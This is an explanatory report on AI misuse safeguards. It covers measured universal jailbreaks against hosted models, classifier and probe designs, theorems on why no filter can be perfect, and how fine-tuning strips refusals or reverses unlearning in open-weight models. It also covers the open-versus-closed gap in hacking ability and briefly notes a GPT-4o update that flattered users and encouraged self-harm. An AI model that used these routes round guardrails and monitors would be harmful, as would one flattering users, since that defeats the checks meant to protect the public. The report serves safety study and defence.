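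Biological misuse is harder partly because companies have aimed extra classifiers at it, and partly because few people have an innocent reason to ask the most dangerous questions. More capable models are not necessarily better protected. In a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted (R² = 0.097). In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, attributes the gains to investment in engineering.

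These results strongly support the critics' first premise, that people can get round the guardrails on hosted models. It is less clear how much danger follows. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. It also points out that its tests measure whether a model complies, and a compliant answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. But once someone finds a universal jailbreak and publishes or sells it, others can use it without repeating the seven hours of work.

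The AI Security Institute has continued to break guardrails in 2026. Its testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated its guardrails several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. In February, the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may become a poor measure of protection.

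The strongest models did better in other tests from 2026. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models, using an automated toolkit that combined known types of attack and sent several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI calculated how much an attacker using this toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

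*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5, or $24 for hacking alone, and at about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next weakest model. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000.

That figure covers only the attacks in the test, from which FAR.AI deliberately left some out, and it assumes an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, attackers with expertise found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Still, the strongest models resist common attacks far better than the weakest. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has worked on such problems for a decade, was until recently fairly pessimistic about building effective defences, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

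Developers' own results also show improvement. In OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol still held against every attack FAR.AI ran, most likely because the classifiers around the model stopped much of what it would have answered, although the two tests used different attacks. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips in an automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

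Guardrails are still difficult to compare between developers. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on three quarters of requests, while Anthropic's researchers look for one that gets the model to answer all eight of their test questions in reasonable detail. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research centre GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether guardrails are effective or to compare them across models.

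### What classifiers cost

A company could block nearly all misuse by refusing nearly everything, so the guardrails' failure rate means little unless we also know how many innocent requests they block. The cost of running the classifiers matters too, because they have to check every request.

Anthropic's original 2025 classifiers refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased computing costs by 23%. Cunningham and colleagues tried to reduce both numbers without weakening protection against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared four designs, starting with their own newer version of the 2025 design.

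| Design | Running cost (first design = 100) | Serious failures per million test queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

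A failure counts as serious here if a technique got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

The big saving in the last row comes from the probe, which estimates whether a conversation is harmful by doing a simple calculation on the intermediate numbers a model produces as it writes an answer. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already produced those numbers. The probe sends only suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. When Anthropic tried the design on real traffic for a month, without letting it block anything, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system as a whole would have refused one query in 2,000.

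The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on protection. People paid to attack the final design made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious failure, which took 30 hours, and nobody got all eight questions answered. But one failure is very little to calculate a rate from. If the final design were no better than the one in the first row, the expected number of failures in that many attempts would be between three and four, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, using automated tools and substantial effort.

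A refusal rate of 0.05% is negligible for most users, but it limits what a company can do with a warning from the classifier. If one query in 100,000 is a real attempt at misuse, the system would block about 50 of those 100,000 queries, and at most one of the blocked queries would be malicious. A company that banned people after a single blocked request would ban almost only innocent users, which helps explain why companies usually wait for a pattern before suspending someone.

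Hacking is a much harder subject to filter than weapons of mass destruction, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to The Hacker News (2026). This figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to block, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions disrupted by mistake. Because a session can contain many queries, the figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05%.

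Tuning can reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut switches on biology questions by about 85% in the company's tests. Users asking about symptoms or laboratory results were among those who benefited. The announcement is about false alarms, so it is not evidence of better protection.

A dispute in June shows why counting jailbreaks is not enough. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government placed export controls on it after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its guardrails. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and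 that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration code.

By that account, the guardrails failed but gave an attacker almost no extra help. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, though it named the other models, so outsiders can check it. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts routine programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

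Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks used for hacking. It scores how much a technique lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A technique that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, even if it completely defeats the classifier. On this scale, a jailbreak becomes less serious once ordinary tools can do what it unlocks. Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category for the later Fable 5.1.

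### Why no filter can be perfect

Some researchers argue that filtering has limits that no amount of engineering can remove. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved several theorems to this effect. The main one concerns filters on the input. Take any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. Then there is some language model, and some source of malicious prompts that is about as quick to run, with two properties:

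- The malicious prompts can make the model produce harmful output.
- No filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the malicious prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes at least a set amount of computation to solve. Cryptographers proposed one in 1996 that requires squaring a number repeatedly, in a form of arithmetic where nobody knows how to skip steps. A model with time to solve such a puzzle can act on information that a filter running for less time cannot recover.

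Ball and colleagues extended the result to models that cooperate with the attacker, for example because they share a secret key. In that case even a much more powerful filter fails, and the proof needs only a weaker cryptographic assumption. They also showed a limit on output filters. For any model, there is a second model and a definition of harm such that all of the second model's outputs are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model does.

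The theorems rule out a filtering method that works for every possible model and attacker. They don't show that filtering fails for Claude or GPT, or indicate what share of real attempts would get through. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. Filtering may still be worthwhile, just as antivirus software is worth running even though no program can detect every possible virus.

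Ball and colleagues reply that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain that stole over $60 million using a flaw people had regarded as theoretical. It would be unwise to assume that nothing similar will occur in practice just because the model is contrived. The assumption that filters are weaker than models is also realistic, since companies use small classifiers to keep costs down. The AI Security Institute warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if the system monitoring it hasn't also improved.

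The proofs apply to filters outside the model. A probe instead uses the model's own intermediate calculations, including any that a separate filter would be too slow to repeat. This fits Ball and colleagues' conclusion that safety can't come from external filters alone, but it doesn't prove that probes catch everything.

### From hours of effort to an estimate of risk

Developers mostly accept that their guardrails are imperfect. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The main reply to critics is that guardrails need only make misuse slow, costly and easy to detect. Even a guardrail that can eventually be broken is useful if the developer detects the attempt and stops it before it succeeds.

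Delay can also help society as a whole. The AI Security Institute notes that the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so dangerous abilities eventually reach developers who don't put guardrails on their models. Strong guardrails on the leading models give defenders an "adaptation buffer", or time to prepare.

Whether a particular delay is long enough depends on what attackers are willing to put up with. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit, offers a way to work this out. It deals with novices, whom the researchers define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and counts only attempts that take more than two weeks. The central formula is a version of the sum for expected harm:

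**R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt**

Here R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful attempt. p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how much time would-be attackers are prepared to spend, so the integral is the average chance of success. To find the harm that its assistant adds, the developer calculates R with the guarded assistant and subtracts R without it.

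The developer accounts for the guardrails in p(t). It starts with the time an attacker would need with an unguarded assistant and adds the time testers needed to get past the guardrails. A separate group of testers tries to get around the identity checks, so that the developer can also add the time an attacker would lose to bans.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people a year are each willing to spend three months on an attack. Two would succeed without AI, and ten would succeed with an unguarded assistant. If getting past the guardrails takes two of the three months, each attacker has only one month left for useful work with the assistant, and we can assume that three would succeed. The guardrails would then reduce the number of successes the assistant adds each year from eight to one.

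The estimate can change suddenly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Attackers then regain the two months they had lost, and the added harm rises towards eight successes a year. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden collapse of the guardrails with example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects. A developer that could repair the guardrails or restrict access within one month would therefore stay below the limit.

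#### Do the assumptions hold?

The method clarifies what a developer would have to show, and the measurements so far suggest that showing it would be hard. Six or seven hours of expert work is a small obstacle to someone planning to spend weeks, unless novices take vastly longer or the developer quickly blocks whatever they find. FAR.AI's prices are also within the hypothetical novice's $30,000 budget, and even $14,000 is less than half of it. In practice, though, a novice would have to build the toolkit and then send huge numbers of suspicious prompts without losing their accounts, and a test of the model alone doesn't measure how hard that is.

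Restricting the argument to novices is reasonable for some biological threats but not for hacking. SecurityWeek quotes Anthropic as expecting that people who could profit from cyberattacks will be motivated to get around its guardrails. Such people can hire experts, and they may work too fast for a monthly response, as the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve the problem of fast attacks.

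The model rests on the assumptions that attempts are independent and that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. A jailbreak that spreads through a forum could easily break both assumptions by helping many attackers at once and attracting new ones.

Developers also have to learn of a jailbreak before they can fix it. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical company pays for reports, buys jailbreaks on the black market and updates its systems every 24 hours. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that real companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. Arrangements with governments work better. Anthropic gave British and American government testers access to its classifiers, and used the weaknesses they found before and after release to improve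 the classifiers.

Some jailbreaks make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. But newer work by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), summarised in PulseAugur's *Advanced jailbreaks show minimal capability loss in frontier AI models*, found that the most sophisticated jailbreaks reduced leading models' abilities very little. A cautious safety case should therefore assume that a jailbroken model keeps its full abilities.

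Finally, the calculation covers only one company's assistant, so it leaves out the harm done by attackers who switch to a less protected assistant or a downloaded model.

Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. The most uncertain ones, such as how many people would attempt an attack and how long they would persist, come from expert judgement because there are hardly any cases to count. The formula is better suited to showing which assumption matters most than to proving that an AI model is safe.

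### When layers fail together

Defence in depth works as well as calculated earlier only if the layers fail independently. In that case, three layers that each miss a fifth of attempts together miss 0.8%.

Now suppose that a tenth of attempts use a universal jailbreak that defeats all three layers, and that each layer misses about 11% of the other attempts. Each layer still misses a fifth of attempts overall, so testing the layers separately would give the same results as before. But together they let through about 10% of attempts, more than twelve times the 0.8% we get by multiplying their miss rates. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely lower that 10%.

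The failure rate that matters for a second layer is how often it fails on attempts that got past the first. Those attempts look more harmless than most, so a similar classifier is likely to make similar mistakes with them.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect. Two separate classifiers trained on the same kind of data tended to give similar scores to the same jailbreak attempts, and combining them brought only modest gains. The probe's scores were less similar to either classifier's, even though its training data came from the same source. Combining the probe with the larger classifier, which Anthropic built on Claude Haiku 4.5, worked much better than using either alone, because the probe detects harm in a different way. This combination also took less compute than running two classifiers.

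In the Anthropic design that uses the least computing, the second classifier checks only what the probe flags. It can't catch an attempt that the probe misses, so multiplying their failure rates would be wrong even if their mistakes were unrelated. Anthropic can compensate by setting the probe to flag anything slightly suspicious, since this takes more computing time but doesn't block the user.

Safeguards outside the conversation can also fail together. Identity checks, account monitoring and bans rely on the company knowing who is using an account. An attacker who steals a customer's API key avoids the identity check because the customer has already passed it. Monitoring then has to distinguish the attacker's requests from the customer's. A ban blocks the customer, while the attacker can switch to another stolen key.

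## What protection survives when anyone can download a model?

Classifiers, account monitoring and bans don't restrict anyone who runs downloaded weights. A developer can publish its filters too, which Casper and colleagues consider very valuable, but the filters are separate programs that users can leave out.

Developers also can't withdraw a faulty model once they have published its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a better version, but nobody would have had to switch to it.

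Downloaded models also pass between many people, often in several countries, and get changed along the way. That makes it difficult to work out who introduced a harmful behaviour and who should be held responsible for it. No one has good information about how people use these models, either.

Some control remains over the largest models because of their size. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has nearly 3 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would fill about 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most people will therefore use such a model through a hosting company, which can monitor and ban them. But a determined attacker can look for a host that does neither, or rent machines and run the model directly.

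### Why trained refusals come off

A downloaded model may still decline a harmful request, because the effects of refusal training remain in its weights after release. But those refusals are easy to remove. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from trillions of words and pieces of words. Refusal training comes later, uses much less data, and changes how the model responds to certain requests while leaving its knowledge largely intact. Fine-tuning can therefore bring back harmful answers without teaching the model anything new. Even people who fine-tune a model for innocent reasons can weaken its refusals by accident.

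Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard in a model's weights. Such safeguards can only make tampering more expensive. Harris wanted tampering to cost nearly as much as training a similar model from scratch.

Researchers have tried to make downloadable models harder to misuse by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, removing dangerous knowledge after training (called unlearning), and training models to withstand tampering.

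### Filtering the training data

If a model was never trained on a dangerous subject, an attacker can't extract the knowledge with a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning, and has to teach it to the model instead. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

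The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed text on topics related to biological weapons. A quick search for specialist terms flagged documents, which a classifier could then examine more closely. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

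The filtered models showed much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. To simulate an attack, the researchers fine-tuned the models on biological text for up to 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights) and 300 million tokens. The filtered models were substantially resistant to this attack, whereas safeguards that developers add after pretraining had mostly failed within a few dozen steps.

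This is the best result so far for any protection inside the weights, but it falls well short of Harris's standard. The 300 million tokens amount to about 0.05% of the text used to train the models, so the experiment doesn't show that restoring the knowledge would cost nearly as much as training a new model. An attacker would still need a large collection of specialist text and some skill in training models, which would probably discourage someone who wanted AI because they lacked expertise.

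Filtering has other limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers supplied it, for example through a search tool. This is a serious limit because real attackers have the internet. The models were also small, and the researchers tested them mostly on questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, not on whether they could help someone complete a project. The filter also removed many harmless documents. Filtering a new model's training data does nothing about the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded.

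### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous malicious users could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. The researchers fine-tuned one version to be as capable as possible at tasks relevant to biological threats, and let it browse the web. They trained another version on hacking competitions, in which it had to break into practice systems.

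Neither version did as well as o3, OpenAI's hosted model at the time, which OpenAI had judged to be below its high-risk threshold in both areas. The biology version might have been slightly more capable than other open-weight models. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the model.

The method improves on testing a model as released, because it measures what an attacker could turn the model into. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because o3 had already beaten most virology experts at troubleshooting. A model could be weaker than o3 and still contain a lot of virology knowledge. The tests also covered only the techniques that OpenAI had in 2025, and people who download the model can keep trying better ones indefinitely.

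OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data for gpt-oss, but according to Casper and colleagues this filtering was ineffective. They suggest that whether filtering works may depend on exactly how a developer does it. Companies often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes their methods hard to compare, but several differences between OpenAI's filtering and the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* could explain the result.

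O'Brien and colleagues filtered broadly, which also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues find that removing text on a whole field of science tends to give lasting protection, while removing a narrow topic doesn't, presumably because a model can work out the missing material from related text. gpt-oss-120b is also about 17 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody knows whether larger models learn more from the remaining text and so need more extensive filtering.

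The tests also differed in that OpenAI's model could look things up, and *Deep Ignorance* had already found that filtering gives little protection when the information is available to the model. This difference might account for much of the disagreement. If so, the less encouraging result is the more realistic one, since an attacker is unlikely to choose a model without web access.

### Unlearning

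Developers must filter training data before an expensive training run, and may discover only at the end that the filter missed something. Unlearning would avoid this problem by removing knowledge from a finished model.

Li, Pan and colleagues introduced one widely used method in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). They trained the model so that its internal values became meaningless when it processed dangerous text but hardly changed for ordinary text. The score of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, fell from 63.7% to 31.2% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

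Low scores like those can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model can no longer retrieve it. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested which in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. They used unlearning methods on a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and then asked it about others that couldn't be inferred from the retraining facts. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy. Since the retraining hadn't supplied the answers, they must still have been in the weights.

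*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods within 16 steps. Unlearning may still help on a hosted model, where users can't change the weights. On a model that anyone can download, current methods mostly hide the targeted knowledge from people who make little effort to recover it.

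### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training starts from the attack. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker fine-tuning the model, measures how dangerous the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would achieve less. In simplified form, the developer looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

**U(θ) + λ × average of H(A(θ)) over many simulated attacks A**

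U(θ) measures how badly the model does ordinary tasks. A(θ) is the weights after an attack, and H measures how harmful the attacked model is. The number λ sets how much usefulness the developer will give up for resistance to attack. Setting λ too low leaves the safeguard weak, and setting it too high makes the model less useful to everyone.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) then re-examined such defences and found that small changes to the tests, even to the random order of the training examples, could make the safeguards fail. The main difficulty is that attackers can use methods the developer didn't think to train against.

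Testing a safeguard also depends on predicting the attack. A safeguard that survives every test may be strong, or the testers may have run the wrong tests, and developers can't repair it after release. Filtering the training data depends less on this prediction, because attackers must supply the missing information whichever method they use.

### Why hacking is harder to filter

Filtering works best when dangerous knowledge is separate from useful knowledge. The two overlap in biology, since vaccine researchers need to know a lot about viruses. But few people need the most dangerous parts of virology, so a developer can remove a lot of that material without many customers noticing.

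Attack and defence overlap in hacking, which makes training data as hard to filter as requests. A programmer who wants to fix a flaw first has to find it, and often has to show that someone could exploit it. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit such closely connected abilities. A developer could remove tutorials on breaking into networks, but the model would still need to understand how programs work, because people buy these models largely for programming.

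A model can also make up for missing knowledge more easily in hacking than in biology. It can run a program, detect that an attack failed and try something else within seconds. In biology, somebody has to go to a laboratory and wait for cells to grow.

#### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tested the idea on a large scale when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company kept general programming material but removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the exercises for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

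To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the model with a similar version trained without the cuts. The test, which Moonshot designed and hasn't published, involved finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin gives scores for two other open-weight models on the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
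| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, version without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered the score by 9.5 points and doubled the share of tasks that the model failed. Yet the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor. The version without the cuts had gained about 57 points over Kimi K3 in a little over three months. If progress was steady, losing 9.5 points set the model back by about two weeks. Comparing the odds of success instead, to account for points being harder to gain near 100%, raises the estimate to about four weeks. Both estimates are rough, but neither suggests a large delay.

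One likely reason for the modest effect is that the model started with whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about hacking. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training on top. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the researchers filtered the training text before the models had learned anything. Moonshot also improved the model's programming, and some of that ability must carry over to hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, the model scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

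The cuts reduced the marginal risk. By Moonshot's figures, the version without them would have been better at hacking than DeepSeek's open model, but the released version was slightly worse. Someone who could already download DeepSeek's model perhaps gained little from Moonshot's. But both models are now available and neither company can withdraw its own, so the residual risk remains.

### How far behind are open models?

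If protections inside the weights are weak, much depends on how capable the published models are. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured how far their hacking ability trails that of the best closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

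The institute used two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, ranging in difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. Each model gets five attempts at each task. The second is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. In a range called The Last Ones, an attack on a company network takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

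GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at the time, did about as well on the separate tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the range, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute gives the range result less weight because it used fewer ranges than tasks and couldn't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

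Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a few weeks later, and the British institute tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times.

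The difference was larger on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The leading closed models achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the victim's machine, for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 for none. The testers had switched off the protective systems around the US models to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have got less help from them. They didn't need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

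The security firm Irregular also found Kimi K3 much more reliable over long hacking tasks than the open-weight models it had tested before. The model kept track of an attack and recovered from mistakes more consistently. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, though, the model's attempts to find new vulnerabilities didn't lead to a confirmed way to do damage.

By December, an open-weight model performed about as well as a closed model from June. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Moonshot's filtered model with Anthropic's on three new cyber ranges with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of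 the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither completed the hardest range. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better or to confirm that they are equally good.

| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Kind of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Separate tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Separate tasks | 4 months |
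| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Ranges | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | New ranges | About 4 months, or 5 to the release of the weights |

For misuse, the date a company publishes a model's weights matters more than the launch date. Between October and November, while Moonshot was hosting Kimi K3.1 Pro, it could still have monitored users or withdrawn the model.

UK AISI concludes that the gap between open-weight and closed models has broadly held, but the danger can grow even if the gap stays the same. Closed models made some of their largest recorded advances in hacking in the spring of 2026, and an open-weight model has now made similar progress. Closed models have advanced again, and two of OpenAI's newer ones, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have completed the range that both Kimi and Mythos 5 failed to complete.

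Moonshot's data cuts may have weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but they didn't keep it below a level that Anthropic had considered dangerous enough to restrict. The model didn't refuse any of the institute's hacking tasks, and the testers didn't need to modify it. Mythos 5 came earlier, but for most people Kimi K3.1 Pro is the first model with this much hacking ability that they can use without a company's permission.

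### What defenders can do with the interval

The gap gives defenders some warning. Organisations with access to the best closed models can use them to search their own software for flaws and fix them before attackers can download an equally capable model. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that the newest models raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

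Ordinary precautions help too. The simulated networks had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders watching them, and on The Last Ones, setting off alarms carried no penalty. An organisation that installs updates and monitors its network should be a harder target. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to take these basic precautions and to use AI in their defences. It expects open-weight models to match the current best closed models in 2027, so organisations have roughly until then to prepare.

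However, companies need time to fix flaws as well as find them. Suppose a software company takes one month to find a flaw and two to write and test a fix, and its customers take another three to install it. The total is six months, which is longer than the latest gap. Hospitals and factories often have equipment they can't easily update. A small firm without access to the best closed models also can't start searching at the beginning of the gap, so it has less warning time.

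Some attackers don't wait for the interval to end and already misuse hosted models with jailbreaks or stolen keys. Once an open-weight model catches up, they no longer risk losing access, and the work may become cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices in July, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. With Kimi K3.1 Pro, each successful attack on the newer ranges cost about $42. At such prices, attackers can afford to fail many times, so they may make more attempts even if their chance of success doesn't rise.

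We can't tell from any of this how long the warning would be for biological weapons. UK AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues put the gap between 3 and 12 months, depending on the ability. The same amount of warning would also be less useful against biological weapons, because nobody can develop, test and distribute a vaccine in a day, which is all a software company needs to send a finished fix to millions of computers.

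## Does releasing a model's weights raise or lower the risk overall?

Most guardrails no longer work once a model's weights are published, but supporters of open release argue that openness also offers protection because outsiders can find a model's flaws, safety researchers can study how it works, defenders can run it privately, and no single company or government controls it. These arguments all have some merit, but not all of them require a developer to publish its newest and most capable model.

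### Openness as a safeguard

The testing of Kimi K3 is a good example of outside scrutiny. UK AISI, a British government body, planned its tests for when Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights. It could then examine the model without Moonshot's help. Such tests require the model's own weights, but a developer can give them privately to a few auditors instead of publishing them. Outsiders can also find some flaws in a hosted model, as they did when GPT-4o began flattering its users.

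Finding a flaw is also less useful in an open-weight model than in ordinary open-source software, where a programmer can read the code and correct the faulty line. Outsiders rarely see what went into a model. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 40 language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that developers had published many of the weights but kept most of the training data and safety tests private.

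Safety research often needs weights, because researchers have to alter a model or look at its internal calculations. But the model can usually be old or small. The work on unlearning and on filtering training data, for example, mostly used small models. An old model that has been downloaded stays the same, so researchers can keep repeating experiments on it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can do this with hosted models once companies retire them, as they regularly do.

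Some research needs the newest models, such as testing whether a safeguard that works on a small model also works on a very large one. A developer could let selected researchers do this on its own computers, but it would then choose who studies its model and might exclude its critics.

The case for private use is stronger. A hospital investigating a break-in may not be allowed to send its records to an AI company. If it runs a downloaded model, the data stay on its own machines, and nobody else can change or withdraw the model during the investigation. A company can change or withdraw a model it hosts, as Anthropic did when it suspended Claude Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026.

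Defenders need better models for some jobs than for others. An older model may be enough to sort through network records, but finding flaws before attackers do takes a model about as good as the attackers'. This is a real argument for publishing strong models, although attackers can download them too. Vetted access to the best hosted models gives defenders a better tool without also giving it to attackers, but only defenders who pass the vetting can use it.

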